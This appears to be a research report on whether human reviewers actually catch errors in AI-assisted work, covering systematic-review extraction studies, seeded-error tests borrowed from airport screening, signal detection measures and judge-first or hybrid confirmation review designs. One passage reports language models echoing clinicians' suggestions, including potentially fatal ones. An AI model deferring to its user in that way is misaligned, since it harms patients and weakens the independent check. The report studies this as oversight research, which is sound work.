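Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, tested AI extraction in six ongoing systematic reviews, a very different task from the ten emissions tables. In one process, a version of Claude (2.1, 3.0 Opus or 3.5 Sonnet) extracted the data and a person checked it. The other process used only people. Adjudicators compared the results for 9,341 data points from 63 studies without knowing which process had produced each entry.

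| | AI with human checking | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entries | 9.0% (95% CI 8.4–9.6) | 11.0% (10.4–11.7) |
| Major errors | 2.5% (2.2–2.8) | 2.7% (2.4–3.1) |
| Sensitivity (share of the reported data that the process extracted correctly) | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Positive predictive value (share of extracted data that was correct) | 99.2% | 98.9% |

The AI process also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. At these rates, the toxicologist's dossier of 500 data points would contain about 45 wrong entries instead of 55, with 12 or 13 major errors either way.

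Most of the errors in both processes were missing data. An empty cell is easier to notice than a wrong number, but papers often leave data out, so a checker who sees "not reported" may believe it and not search the paper again.

This is good evidence for the combined process of AI and human checking. It comes from real reviews and many data points, and the AI process was faster without being less accurate. The models are old, so the same process might do better with current ones. The size of the advantage is less certain because, as Gartlehner and colleagues acknowledge, comparing the entries and classifying errors took subjective judgement. The two processes disagreed on 22.8% of entries, more than their combined error rates, so the adjudicators must sometimes have accepted both versions. An earlier preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, concluded that a language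 model "can improve accuracy". The journal version concludes only that AI assistance may be a viable and more efficient alternative.

The comparison does not by itself show how many AI errors the checkers caught. The 9.0% is what was left after their check, and that depends on how many errors the AI had made in the first place:

errors left = AI's errors × (1 − catch rate) + errors the checker added.

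If the checkers added none, very different catch rates would all lead to 9.0%.

| AI's error rate before the check | Catch rate that leaves 9.0% |
|---|---|
| 9% | 0% |
| 14% | 36% |
| 20% | 55% |
| 30% | 70% |

The 14% row uses the median extraction error of the 2023 and 2024 tools in the review that Cox and colleagues cite. It gives a catch rate of about a third, but this is only a rough estimate because those tools worked on other papers and questions. In the first row, the human check contributes nothing, and the whole advantage over people working alone comes from a better first draft.

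*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction*, a newer study, may also fail to show how many AI errors human checkers catch. It will compare data extraction by Claude Sonnet 4.6 plus a human checker with extraction by two people, using 100 trials of children's health in Canada. An adjudicator will look up the right answer only where the two teams disagree. If both teams make the same mistake, nobody will find it, and the study will count the entry as agreement.

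The researchers will also keep the model's unchecked output, which is needed to measure a catch rate, but they plan to compare it only with the entries on which the teams disagreed. Suppose the model writes 16 injuries, the checker corrects this to 6, and the human team also has 6. The teams now agree, so the comparison leaves out this correction. It is therefore more likely to include errors the checker missed than errors the checker caught.

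### Acceptance, speed and review scores

Several other experiments report figures that resemble catch rates but are not. The oldest tested RobotReviewer, a machine-learning tool that suggests risk-of-bias ratings for randomised trials and highlights the text behind them. In *Using RobotReviewer to assist humans in conducting risk of bias assessments*, Soboczenski, Trikalinos and colleagues gave 41 volunteers four trial reports each, two with suggestions and two without. The volunteers worked faster with the tool, accepted 301 of its 328 ratings (91.8%) and left 62% of its highlights unchanged.

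Soboczenski and colleagues concluded that the volunteers did not accept the suggestions automatically. The edited highlights support this, but the ratings are inconclusive. The volunteers changed 8.2% of the tool's ratings, so they caught at most 82% of its errors if 10% of the ratings were wrong, 41% if 20% were wrong and 27% if 30% were wrong. Without an independent set of correct ratings, we can't tell whether the volunteers accepted most ratings because the tool was accurate or because they were inattentive.

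In *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues (2026) report a small trial in which four physicians and a pharmacist filled in 20 forms about papers on mpox, an infectious disease. They used a summary by OpenAI's o3 for nine forms and no AI for the other eleven. A single specialist, who was the study's first author but did not know which forms involved AI, judged all 20 to be correct. The AI saved an average of 7.9 minutes per form, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 minutes lost to 17.3 saved. Challener and O'Horo criticised this trial for testing only easy fields.

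Nine correct forms out of nine are weak evidence of safety. If 28% of AI-assisted forms contained an error, nine in a row would still be correct about one time in 20. Ishikane and colleagues also don't report how many errors the o3 summaries contained. If there were none, the perfect score doesn't measure how well the reviewers catch errors.

The largest experiment took place at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference with 24,661 submissions. The organisers randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of two policies. One banned language models from reviewing, while the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to assess the paper. Kim and colleagues found that the policies made almost no difference to outcomes. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers randomly switched to the ban and 26.5% of those that stayed under the looser policy,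 with average scores of 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews were about 7% longer under the looser policy. The senior researchers who oversaw the reviews rated them very slightly higher, but the difference disappeared when Kim and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper.

The organisers planted no errors, so these results can't show whether AI helped reviewers find errors. Two groups of reviewers could give the same average score even if they noticed different flaws or both missed most of them.

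Many reviewers also ignored the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy reported at least one forbidden use. Among reviewers whom the organisers had assigned at random, a detection tool classed 48% of the reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the looser policy, a gap of only 13 percentage points. When Kim and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, their confidence interval allowed for an average score difference of about 0.07 points. If AI use differed in only 13% of reviews, it could have changed each of those scores by about half a point (0.07 / 0.13) without the experiment detecting it. The survey suggests a much larger gap in use, 22.5% under the ban against 91.5% under the looser policy, in which case the undetected change could be only about 0.1 points. The tool detects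 AI-written text and would miss a reviewer who only asked a model to explain the paper, so the true gap in use probably lies between the two estimates.

An agency should take the rule-breaking seriously even though the scores barely changed, because the agency is relying on a human to do the checking. A tired reviewer with 500 data points to check might well paste them into a chatbot, and a chatbot running on the same model that prepared the dossier could repeat the original error.

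### Why the results differ

The measured catch rates range from about 1% to 82%, and crowdworkers achieved the highest one.

| Study | Checkers | What they had to find | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah's conference experiment | Machine-learning researchers | A blatant error in a paper | 1 in 79 |
| Schroter and colleagues | *BMJ* reviewers | Nine major errors in a trial report | 29–33% |
| Beck and colleagues | Crowdworkers | A wrong AI value beside its source table | 31–82%, depending on the error |

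The crowdworkers had a much easier task than the peer reviewers, who had to search an entire paper for problems that nobody had told them about. Each screen directed the crowdworkers to one number with its source next to it, and they answered a yes-or-no question. Pointing to the right place also helps an AI. Makkuni reports that in Shah's experiment, GPT-4 found the blatant error every time but found the less apparent one only when the researchers directed it to the relevant part of the paper.

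Errors were also common in the emissions tables. More than half of the values in the last seven tables were wrong, whereas GPT-5.5 got about 4% of facts wrong in the best extraction audit. If rare errors are harder to catch, the crowdworkers' 82% catch rate is too optimistic for a modern dossier.

These low catch rates are consistent with the good result in live reviews, because a weak check on a good draft can leave fewer errors than people make working from scratch. If an AI gets 10% of entries wrong and the checker catches a tenth of those errors, 9% of entries remain wrong, compared with the 11% that people got wrong alone. An agency could reasonably prefer that process, but it would be wrong to describe the human check as a safeguard.

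The evidence on incentives is also mixed. In the emissions experiment, a small chance of winning a 75 pence bonus had no effect, while students in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's cockpit simulation made fewer errors when they had to answer for their performance. These results could both be right, because accountability is a different kind of pressure from a possible bonus.

Studies also disagree on whether people check a machine's work less strictly than a person's. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, had education experts review student work with a deliberately inaccurate score, labelled as given by either an AI or a human. The experts were more than 1,300 teachers in Greece, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. When the score was too harsh, the teachers' corrections left a 22% larger gap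 if it was labelled as an AI's, as The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports. When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. In the medical experiment that Sánchez describes, wrong advice did similar damage under either label. The teachers were adjusting a mark while the physicians were making a diagnosis, so the label may matter more when there is no single right answer, but neither experiment tested that.

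The toxicologist's review probably differs most from the emissions experiment in how many values are checked. The crowdworkers judged every value, while she can check 120 of her 500 data points in a four-hour afternoon, or 24%, at two minutes each. If she picks them at random and catches 80% of the copying errors among them, she catches 19% of the copying errors in the dossier. If she catches errors that require applying a rule at the crowdworkers' rate of 31%, she catches about 7% of those in the dossier.

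## How to measure whether a sign-off is substantive

An agency has to measure how well its own toxicologist checks a dossier, because published catch rates vary too much to predict it. How often she corrects the AI is a misleading measure, though it is the easiest to count.

Let e be the share of the AI's entries that are wrong, and c the catch rate. If the reviewer adds no errors of her own, she corrects a share ec of all entries and leaves a share e(1 − c) wrong. For 500 data points:

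| AI's error rate (e) | Catch rate (c) | Errors in the draft | Errors left | Share of entries corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 70% | 20 | 6 | 2.8% |
| 4% | 20% | 20 | 16 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 70% | 5 | 1.5 | 0.7% |

A good reviewer of a very accurate AI can correct about as many entries as a poor reviewer of a less accurate AI, so the agency can't tell from a low correction rate who is rubber-stamping. It could work out the share of errors a reviewer catches (c) if it knew the AI's error rate (e), but someone would have to check the AI's entries independently to find that rate.

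### Planting known errors

Seeding errors is a more direct method. The agency plants known errors in a file, counts how many the reviewer finds, and then removes any planted errors that are left. Suppose it plants 20 errors in the liver dossier, and the toxicologist finds 14 of them along with 14 real ones. She has found 70% of the planted errors. If the real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones, the AI made about 14/0.7 = 20 errors, and about 6 remain.

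That estimate is reliable only if the fake errors are as hard to catch as the real ones. If she catches only half of the real errors, she will find 10, and the agency will wrongly conclude that there were about 14. The safest approach is to copy mistakes the AI has made, as Beck and colleagues did for their emissions tables. The mix of error types also matters, since their participants caught far more misspelt numbers than broken rules. An agency can also delete a known harm study from the dossier to see whether the reviewer notices.

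The reviewer should know that some dossiers contain seeded errors, but not which dossiers or how many errors. The safest way for the agency to remove the seeded errors is to keep a clean copy of each dossier. After the review, it transfers her corrections of real errors to that copy, reruns the pooled analysis, and asks her to sign the result.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of an expert's true catch rate, c, even if her score is perfect. If c were 86%, she would still find 20 out of 20 about one time in 20 (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05), so the 95% lower bound on c after a perfect score is about 86%. If she finds 14 of 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%.

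The score also counts errors that the reviewer never looked at, so even a careful reviewer will score badly if she has time for only a quarter of the data points.

It takes fewer tests to expose a rubber-stamping reviewer than to certify a good one. Suppose the agency plants one material error in each of five dossiers and a reviewer signs all five. Someone who refuses 70% of such dossiers would sign all five only about once in 400 tries (0.3^5 ≈ 0.002). The test doesn't show whether the agency would have heeded a refusal.

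### What airports have learned

Airports have seeded errors for decades. Their software projects stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs onto the scans of some real bags, typically 1% to 4%. A security officer who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether it was a projected image. If it was, the officer has to examine the same bag again without the image. Otherwise, staff search the bag.

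In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million such tests of 728 officers at one European airport over four years to find out how many tests it takes to tell good officers from weaker ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. As long as the average officer found fewer than 90% of the projected threats, about 100 tests per officer were needed to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression or for comparing groups.

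They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if a score has consequences for the individual. Averaged over the four years, reaching 0.8 took 214 tests and reaching 0.9 took 481. At 20 seeded errors per dossier, an agency would need about 5 dossiers for 100 tests, 11 for 214 and 24 for 481. These numbers apply to toxicologists only if they differ from one another about as much as security officers do, which nobody seems to have measured.

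The scores did predict performance against real objects. The airport also ran 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle in real prohibited items. The odds that an officer found the item rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in the officer's projection score. But officers found only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the projected threats. An agency should likewise expect its reviewers to catch a smaller share of real errors than of seeded ones.

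The test also became less informative over time. Average scores rose, perhaps because officers improved or had seen the same images before, and the number of tests needed for a reliability of 0.7 grew from 93 to 189. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace easy images as the average score approaches 90%. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* had already recommended a large, representative library of threats in 2005.

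### Detection and the habit of accepting

A reviewer who flags every data point catches every error, but her flags say nothing about which values are wrong. Signal detection theory therefore separates how well a person tells wrong values from right ones and how readily she objects. It uses the hit rate H, which is the share of wrong values she flags (her catch rate), and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of right values she flags. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, give the usual measure of ability as

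d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). If d′ is 0, she flags wrong and right values equally often.

Her readiness to object depends on how much doubt she needs before she flags something. Textbooks call this threshold the criterion and write it as c. To avoid confusion with the catch rate, call it k:

k = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

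A high k means that she is reluctant to object. Here are three hypothetical reviewers of a dossier with 20 wrong values and 480 right ones:

| Reviewer | H | F | Wrong values flagged | Right values flagged | d′ | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 70% | 10% | 14 | 48 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Reluctant | 30% | 1% | 6 | 5 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Indiscriminate | 70% | 60% | 14 | 288 | 0.3 | −0.4 |

The careful and indiscriminate reviewers have the same catch rate, but the indiscriminate one is mostly guessing and probably needs more time or training. The reluctant reviewer seems as able as the careful one and might catch more if the agency stopped rewarding quick approvals.

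The same measures work for whole dossiers. The toxicologist signs 98 of every 100 sound dossiers and 95 of every 100 flawed ones. Her d′ is only 0.4, which means she can hardly tell the two apart, and her k is 1.8, which means she is strongly inclined to sign.

The tie between the careful and the reluctant reviewer depends on an assumption, however. When Sterchi and colleagues told 31 airport officers to flag bags more readily, their d′ fell, although their ability had presumably not changed. A likely reason is that some threats are much harder to see than others, so the evidence for a threat varies more than the evidence for a harmless bag. Sterchi and colleagues recommend also reporting a measure that allows for this:

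d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(F)], with s = 0.5.

The careful reviewer scores 1.5 on this measure and the reluctant one 0.8. Errors in a dossier also vary in difficulty, so an agency should probably calculate both.

Planting errors can itself change a reviewer's threshold for objecting. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people flag less when targets are rare, so both their hits and false alarms fall. Planting errors makes them more common, which may make a reviewer more willing to object. That helps if the agency keeps planting them, but a one-month trial would probably overstate how many errors she catches after the trial ends.

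### Why two checks may not multiply

An agency might add a second reviewer. If each misses 30% of the errors and their misses are unrelated, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If their misses have a correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m),

where m is the share that each misses alone. With m = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, that is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 19.5%. Of 20 errors, about 4 survive both checks instead of about 2.

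The second reviewer contributes much less than her overall catch rate suggests. She catches 70% of all errors but only 35% of those the first reviewer missed (10.5 of every 30).

Reviewers' misses can be correlated even if they never speak to each other, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose half the errors are easy and half are hard, and two reviewers each miss 5% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones. Each reviewer then misses 30% overall. If their misses are independent within each group, both miss the same error in (0.05² + 0.55²)/2, or about 15%, of cases, a correlation of about 0.3.

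An agency can test whether sign-off is substantive by planting errors in a dossier, giving it to both reviewers, and measuring the share of those errors that neither finds. If that share is close to what one reviewer misses alone, a different kind of check would help more than another reviewer.

### Time, edits, written reasons and appeals

Most organisations don't seed errors, so outsiders have to judge their reviews by weaker signs, such as how long each one takes. The best-known case is PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), a system at the American health insurer Cigna that compares the test or treatment on a bill with a list of diagnoses that justify it. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's doctors had used the system to deny more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said doctors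 signed the denials in batches without opening patient files, and one said it took only 10 seconds to do 50.

Cigna disputes this account. In a press release, Cigna (2023) said PxDx was simple code-matching software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", which covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and ran only after patients had received treatment. In a longer reply, Cigna said that the system automatically paid 94% of the claims it reviewed, and that medical directors reviewed those with mismatched codes. But the former executive who developed the system told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed the claims with mismatched codes.

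If the figure of 1.2 seconds is right, the doctors can't have weighed each patient's case, because nobody can read a medical file that fast. The denials could still all have been right if the list was sound and the codes were correct, but the signatures would have added nothing. Long review times are even harder to interpret, since Beck and colleagues' participants spent as long on the errors they missed as on those they caught.

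A California lawsuit against Cigna tests whether such a signature is enough. The plaintiffs say their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Under Cigna's reading of that promise, an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), so the claim that Cigna breached its duty to plan members could go ahead.

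The ruling does not establish how Cigna's doctors worked, because at that stage a court generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. The judge also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits, because the plaintiffs had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. On the evidence available, PxDx had not processed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. Cigna (2025) later denied in its formal answer that PxDx is an "algorithm".

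The *Joint Stipulation* that the two sides filed in August 2026 proposed that the plaintiffs ask by 29 October for permission to sue on behalf of a wider group, with arguments on that request running until March 2027. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

Edits and written reasons are also weaker evidence of review than they appear. A reviewer can reword a dossier without opening a source, so an agency should count factual corrections separately from wording changes. Written reasons can be boilerplate. One patient in ProPublica's investigation received a letter, signed by a Cigna doctor, saying his $350 vitamin D test was "not medically necessary". A reason is better evidence of review if it includes something the reviewer could have learned only from the source, such as why a trial excluded certain patients.

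The patient appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. An independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Few people pursue an appeal that far, and one internal document estimated that only 5% would appeal a PxDx denial.

It is therefore hard to calculate an error rate from denials overturned on appeal. ProPublica later cited congressional committee figures on a different part of Cigna's business, requests for pre-treatment approval under its Medicare Advantage plans. Patients appealed about one in five denials and won about 80% of those appeals. The share of all denials that were wrong would be about 16% if every unappealed denial was correct, but about 80% if the appealed denials were typical. Overturned decisions are even weaker evidence of the error rate for evidence dossiers, because patients harmed by a drug will rarely learn that its dossier left out six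 studies.

### Objections to seeding

If someone needs ten minutes to devise, place and record each seeded error, 20 errors take more than three hours, nearly as long as the toxicologist's afternoon of checking. She also spends part of that afternoon on planted errors instead of real ones. An agency can save time by seeding only some dossiers, but someone could still forget to remove an error. One leftover error could do more harm than the test prevents, which is a good reason to restore a clean copy automatically.

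Experts may also see seeding as a trap. Airport officers know about the tests, and under EU rules those who score too low must retrain and pass an exam before they return to work. Some airports tie rewards or penalties to the scores. An evidence agency would be unwise to start by judging individual experts this way, since a score of 14 out of 20 could come from an excellent reviewer or a poor one. Pooling scores across experts can show much sooner whether one way of organising reviews works better than another, and experts would probably resent it less.

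The hardest objection to answer is that reviewers may learn to hunt for planted errors. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 airport officers rate 600 projected threats. The officers judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that officers might look for such flaws instead of weapons. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray but 8% for those projected onto bags, so careful placement helps. In a dossier, a planted number that doesn't match the table's totals would be a similar giveaway.

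Buser and colleagues also warn that officers who only ever see projected threats may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no projection. The toxicologist might similarly take a suspicious number less seriously once she learns that nobody planted it. Partly for this reason, Buser and colleagues say airports still need covert tests with real objects. The equivalent for dossiers is to have someone independently re-extract a random sample of entries after sign-off, without planting anything.

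An agency should repeat whichever test it uses. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they get used to it. They propose staggering when people gain and lose access to the algorithm. Comparing reviewers who have used the AI for a year with those who start today shows the effect of habit. Comparing reviewers who have just lost access with those who never had it shows whether using the AI has weakened or improved their own skills.

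## Having the expert judge before seeing the AI's answer

If tests show that the toxicologist signs flawed dossiers about as readily as sound ones, her agency could switch to judge-first review, in which she records her own judgement before she sees the AI's. For example, she reads a trial, writes down 6 injuries in the placebo group, and only then learns that the AI's table has 16. She now has to explain the discrepancy. If she had started from the table, she could have accepted the 16 without doing anything.

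### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

Forensic scientists have turned this idea into a written procedure, partly because of a mistake the FBI made in 2004. It wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, to a fingerprint from the investigation of the Madrid train bombings after a computer search listed his print as a possible match. According to the US Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG), a panel of experts concluded that the examiner had not fully analysed the crime-scene print before running the search, which led him to disregard important differences between the two prints. The panel also thought that the power of the computer match and the pressure of a high-profile case had influenced his first judgement.

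The FBI then revised its rules. According to slides published by NIST, the US standards institute, examiners must document a thorough analysis of the crime-scene print before comparing it with a known one. If they later rely on a feature that differs from that first analysis, they must record it separately. A colleague who verifies the result must complete and document a separate analysis. *Biased and Biasing* links the change to the inspector general's findings on circular reasoning, in which examiners notice a detail in the suspect's clear print and then believe they see it in the smudged one.

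This order of work is known as linear sequential unmasking. It also limits how far examiners may change their first analysis after seeing the reference material, according to *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*. An expanded version sets the order of the other information the examiner needs. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information should come first. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) describes a worksheet that helps laboratories do this in casework. The method is harder to apply outside the laboratory, and it is still unclear how investigators could use it when they examine a scene, according to *Decision-making at the crime scene*.

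Judging first matters because a computer's ranking can change what people see. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes a study in which researchers shuffled the results of fingerprint searches before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was.

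In their own experiment, Stewart and Kukucka had 149 people compare a suspect's face with three candidates, which were randomly assigned confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. On average, participants rated the candidates' similarity to the suspect at 4.2, 3.6 and 3.2 respectively on a seven-point scale. But the scores did not affect which candidate they identified as the criminal. The participants were members of the public, so trained examiners might respond differently, and only one set of faces had the scores.

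Some fingerprint examiners want laboratories to remove the scores and shuffle the list. At almost no cost, an agency could do the same with a dossier by hiding the AI's relevance scores and quality ratings and shuffling the 34 studies until the toxicologist has read them.

### Making people think before they see advice

Cognitive forcing measures interrupt automatic acceptance of an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them on 199 crowdworkers. Participants looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered advice that was wrong for about a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its answer and an explanation immediately. Others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

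| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | AI's answer shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The three forcing measures more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, and they didn't lower overall accuracy. But people with no AI still did much better on the meals the AI got wrong. The measures did not differ significantly from one another, so it is unclear whether writing down an answer first works better than a 30-second wait.

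People who liked and trusted a design more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. An agency that lets its experts choose the review form they like best may therefore end up with the one that catches the fewest errors.

Other tests of forcing have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric assessments of violence risk, in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding mental work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several designs for reviewing AI-written plans and drafts and found few significant differences in how often people overlooked errors.

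### What happens when experts go first

Experts who judge first may ignore the AI afterwards. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven of them saw the AI's assessment together with the image. The other eight recorded their own assessment first, then saw the AI's and could revise their answers. These eight changed their answer only about 5% of the time when the AI disagreed with them.

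On findings where radiologists usually agree with each other, those who judged first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) but less often when it was right (94% against 96%). With so few radiologists, chance could explain gaps this small. If the gaps are real, judging first improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than a third of the time, because the gain when it is wrong is twice the loss when it is right. The AI in this study was wrong on about 6% of all findings.

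Radiologists who judged first took about as long as those who saw the AI's assessment from the start, averaging 191 seconds per image compared with 189, although individual radiologists varied a lot.

The randomised trial by Everett and colleagues also found no clear overall effect of order. Physicians who saw GPT-4's analysis first scored 85% on average, and those who gave their own answer first scored 82%. The difference of 3.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6) could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps, as described earlier. But the researchers planted no errors in the AI's analysis, so the trial can't show which order helps physicians catch more of them.

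Experts might be more willing to use an AI's advice if it sometimes withholds advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had people make personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it. The advice was equally good in both conditions. People who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of the advice they received when the AI was selective, while the others tended to accept less. The experiment measured how knowledgeable people felt, so its results may not apply to toxicologists.

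A judge-first review also has to hide the expert's answer from the AI. In Everett and colleagues' trial, when the AI received the physician's diagnoses first, it often repeated them. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, testing 21 configurations of eight newer models on 61 published medical cases, with and without notes from a fictional clinician. When the clinician's notes left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it in their own lists 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was nearly 30 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

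The notes also contained bad suggestions for what to do next. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the suggestions that experts had judged potentially fatal, and GPT-5 on its highest reasoning setting repeated 26%. Lopez and colleagues tried telling three models that the clinician was uncertain, and it helped in all three. An agency can avoid the problem more simply by saving the AI's answer before the toxicologist enters hers.

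### The hybrid confirmation tree

In a hybrid confirmation tree, a human and an AI judge a case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second human, who also works without the AI's advice, breaks the tie. At least one human has therefore always chosen the final answer.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared this procedure with the usual one, in which an AI advises and a person decides. They reanalysed 10 existing datasets with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. Four were medical, covering skin cancer and bowel growths. The others covered online reviews, deepfake videos, news headlines and predictions of whether offenders would be rearrested. For each case, they took every pair of people who had judged it without AI and worked out what the tree would have decided.

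The tree was more accurate than AI advice in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The average gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). Disagreements required a second human in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

The tree was usually more accurate even when the AI's advice came with an explanation. Four of the datasets had 16 versions with explanations between them, and the tree was more accurate in 11, about equal in two and less accurate in three. Those three all came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right only 51% of the time on it, so their tiebreaks were little better than chance.

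The tree helped weak performers most. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, it beat AI advice by 8 points when the first human was in the bottom third for accuracy and by 1.9 points when that person was in the top third. The choice of tiebreaker also mattered, so an agency with one outstanding toxicologist and several junior ones would probably benefit more from having her settle disagreements than make first judgements.

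To see where the gain comes from, let h be the accuracy of each human and q the accuracy of the AI. If everyone's errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is

hq + h(1 − q)h + (1 − h)qh.

In the first term, the first human and the AI are both right. In the second, the AI is wrong and both humans are right. In the third, the first human is wrong, but the AI and the tiebreaker are right.

For AI advice, let r be the share of correct advice that people follow when it contradicts their own answer, and w the share of wrong advice they follow. Assuming people never change an answer that the AI agrees with, their accuracy is

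hq + h(1 − q)(1 − w) + (1 − h)qr.

In Berger and colleagues' data, people followed contradictory advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. With a human accuracy of 0.8 and an AI accuracy of 0.9, the results are

tree: 0.72 + 0.064 + 0.144 = 0.928

AI advice: 0.72 + 0.064 + 0.061 = 0.845.

The AI alone would score 0.9, so in this example the tree improves on it while the advised human does worse.

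The middle terms are equal, so both procedures correct 64 of every 100 AI errors. The tree's whole advantage comes from the last term, which covers cases where the AI is right and the first human is wrong. A person who has already answered tends to stick to that answer, as the veterinary radiologists did, while a tiebreaker has no earlier answer to defend.

### A better average can hide more AI errors

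The formulas assume that humans and the AI make unrelated mistakes, but in the real data they often made the same ones. When the first human and the AI disagreed, the tiebreaker sided with the AI in 71% of cases where the AI was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of cases where it was wrong. People who received wrong advice that contradicted their own answer rejected that advice 80% of the time.

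The tree therefore did worse when the AI was wrong, which is when a safeguard matters. In those cases, it was right about 12 percentage points less often than people with AI advice and 17 points less often than people working alone. Its average was still better because it did 10.4 points better when the AI was right, which happened 77% of the time. If those gaps stayed the same, the tree would have the better average whenever the AI was right more than 53% of the time.

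Using the measured tiebreak rates changes the worked example considerably. In the last column, the first human's accuracy is still 0.8 and the AI's is still 0.9.

| | AI advice | Tree with independent errors | Tree with measured tiebreak rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 84.5% | 92.8% | 88.5% |
| AI errors corrected, out of 100 | 64 | 64 | 38 |
| First human's errors corrected when the AI is right, out of 100 | 34 | 80 | 71 |

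The tree is still more accurate overall than AI advice, but it corrects far fewer of the AI's errors. It is also less accurate than the AI alone, which would achieve 90%. An agency that wants the most right answers could therefore reasonably choose a different procedure from one that wants protection from the AI's mistakes. An agency that tells the public that a human guards against AI errors should judge the procedure by the second row.

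The comparison has two limitations. Berger and colleagues assembled the trees from existing answers, so none of the tiebreakers knew they were settling a disagreement. A toxicologist who knows a colleague and the AI disagree might look harder. In at least four of the 10 datasets, the people who got AI advice had also answered the question before seeing it, so the study doesn't show that the tree beats AI-first review by removing anchoring. For those datasets, it compares letting the same person revise a first judgement with bringing in someone else. Revision seems to catch more AI errors, while bringing in someone else gives more right answers.

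An earlier paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), compared the tree with a majority vote of three humans. In six datasets, the tree was up to 10 points more accurate and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. Their calculations also show that if humans and the AI make nearly identical decisions, the tree can't beat both the human vote and the AI alone.

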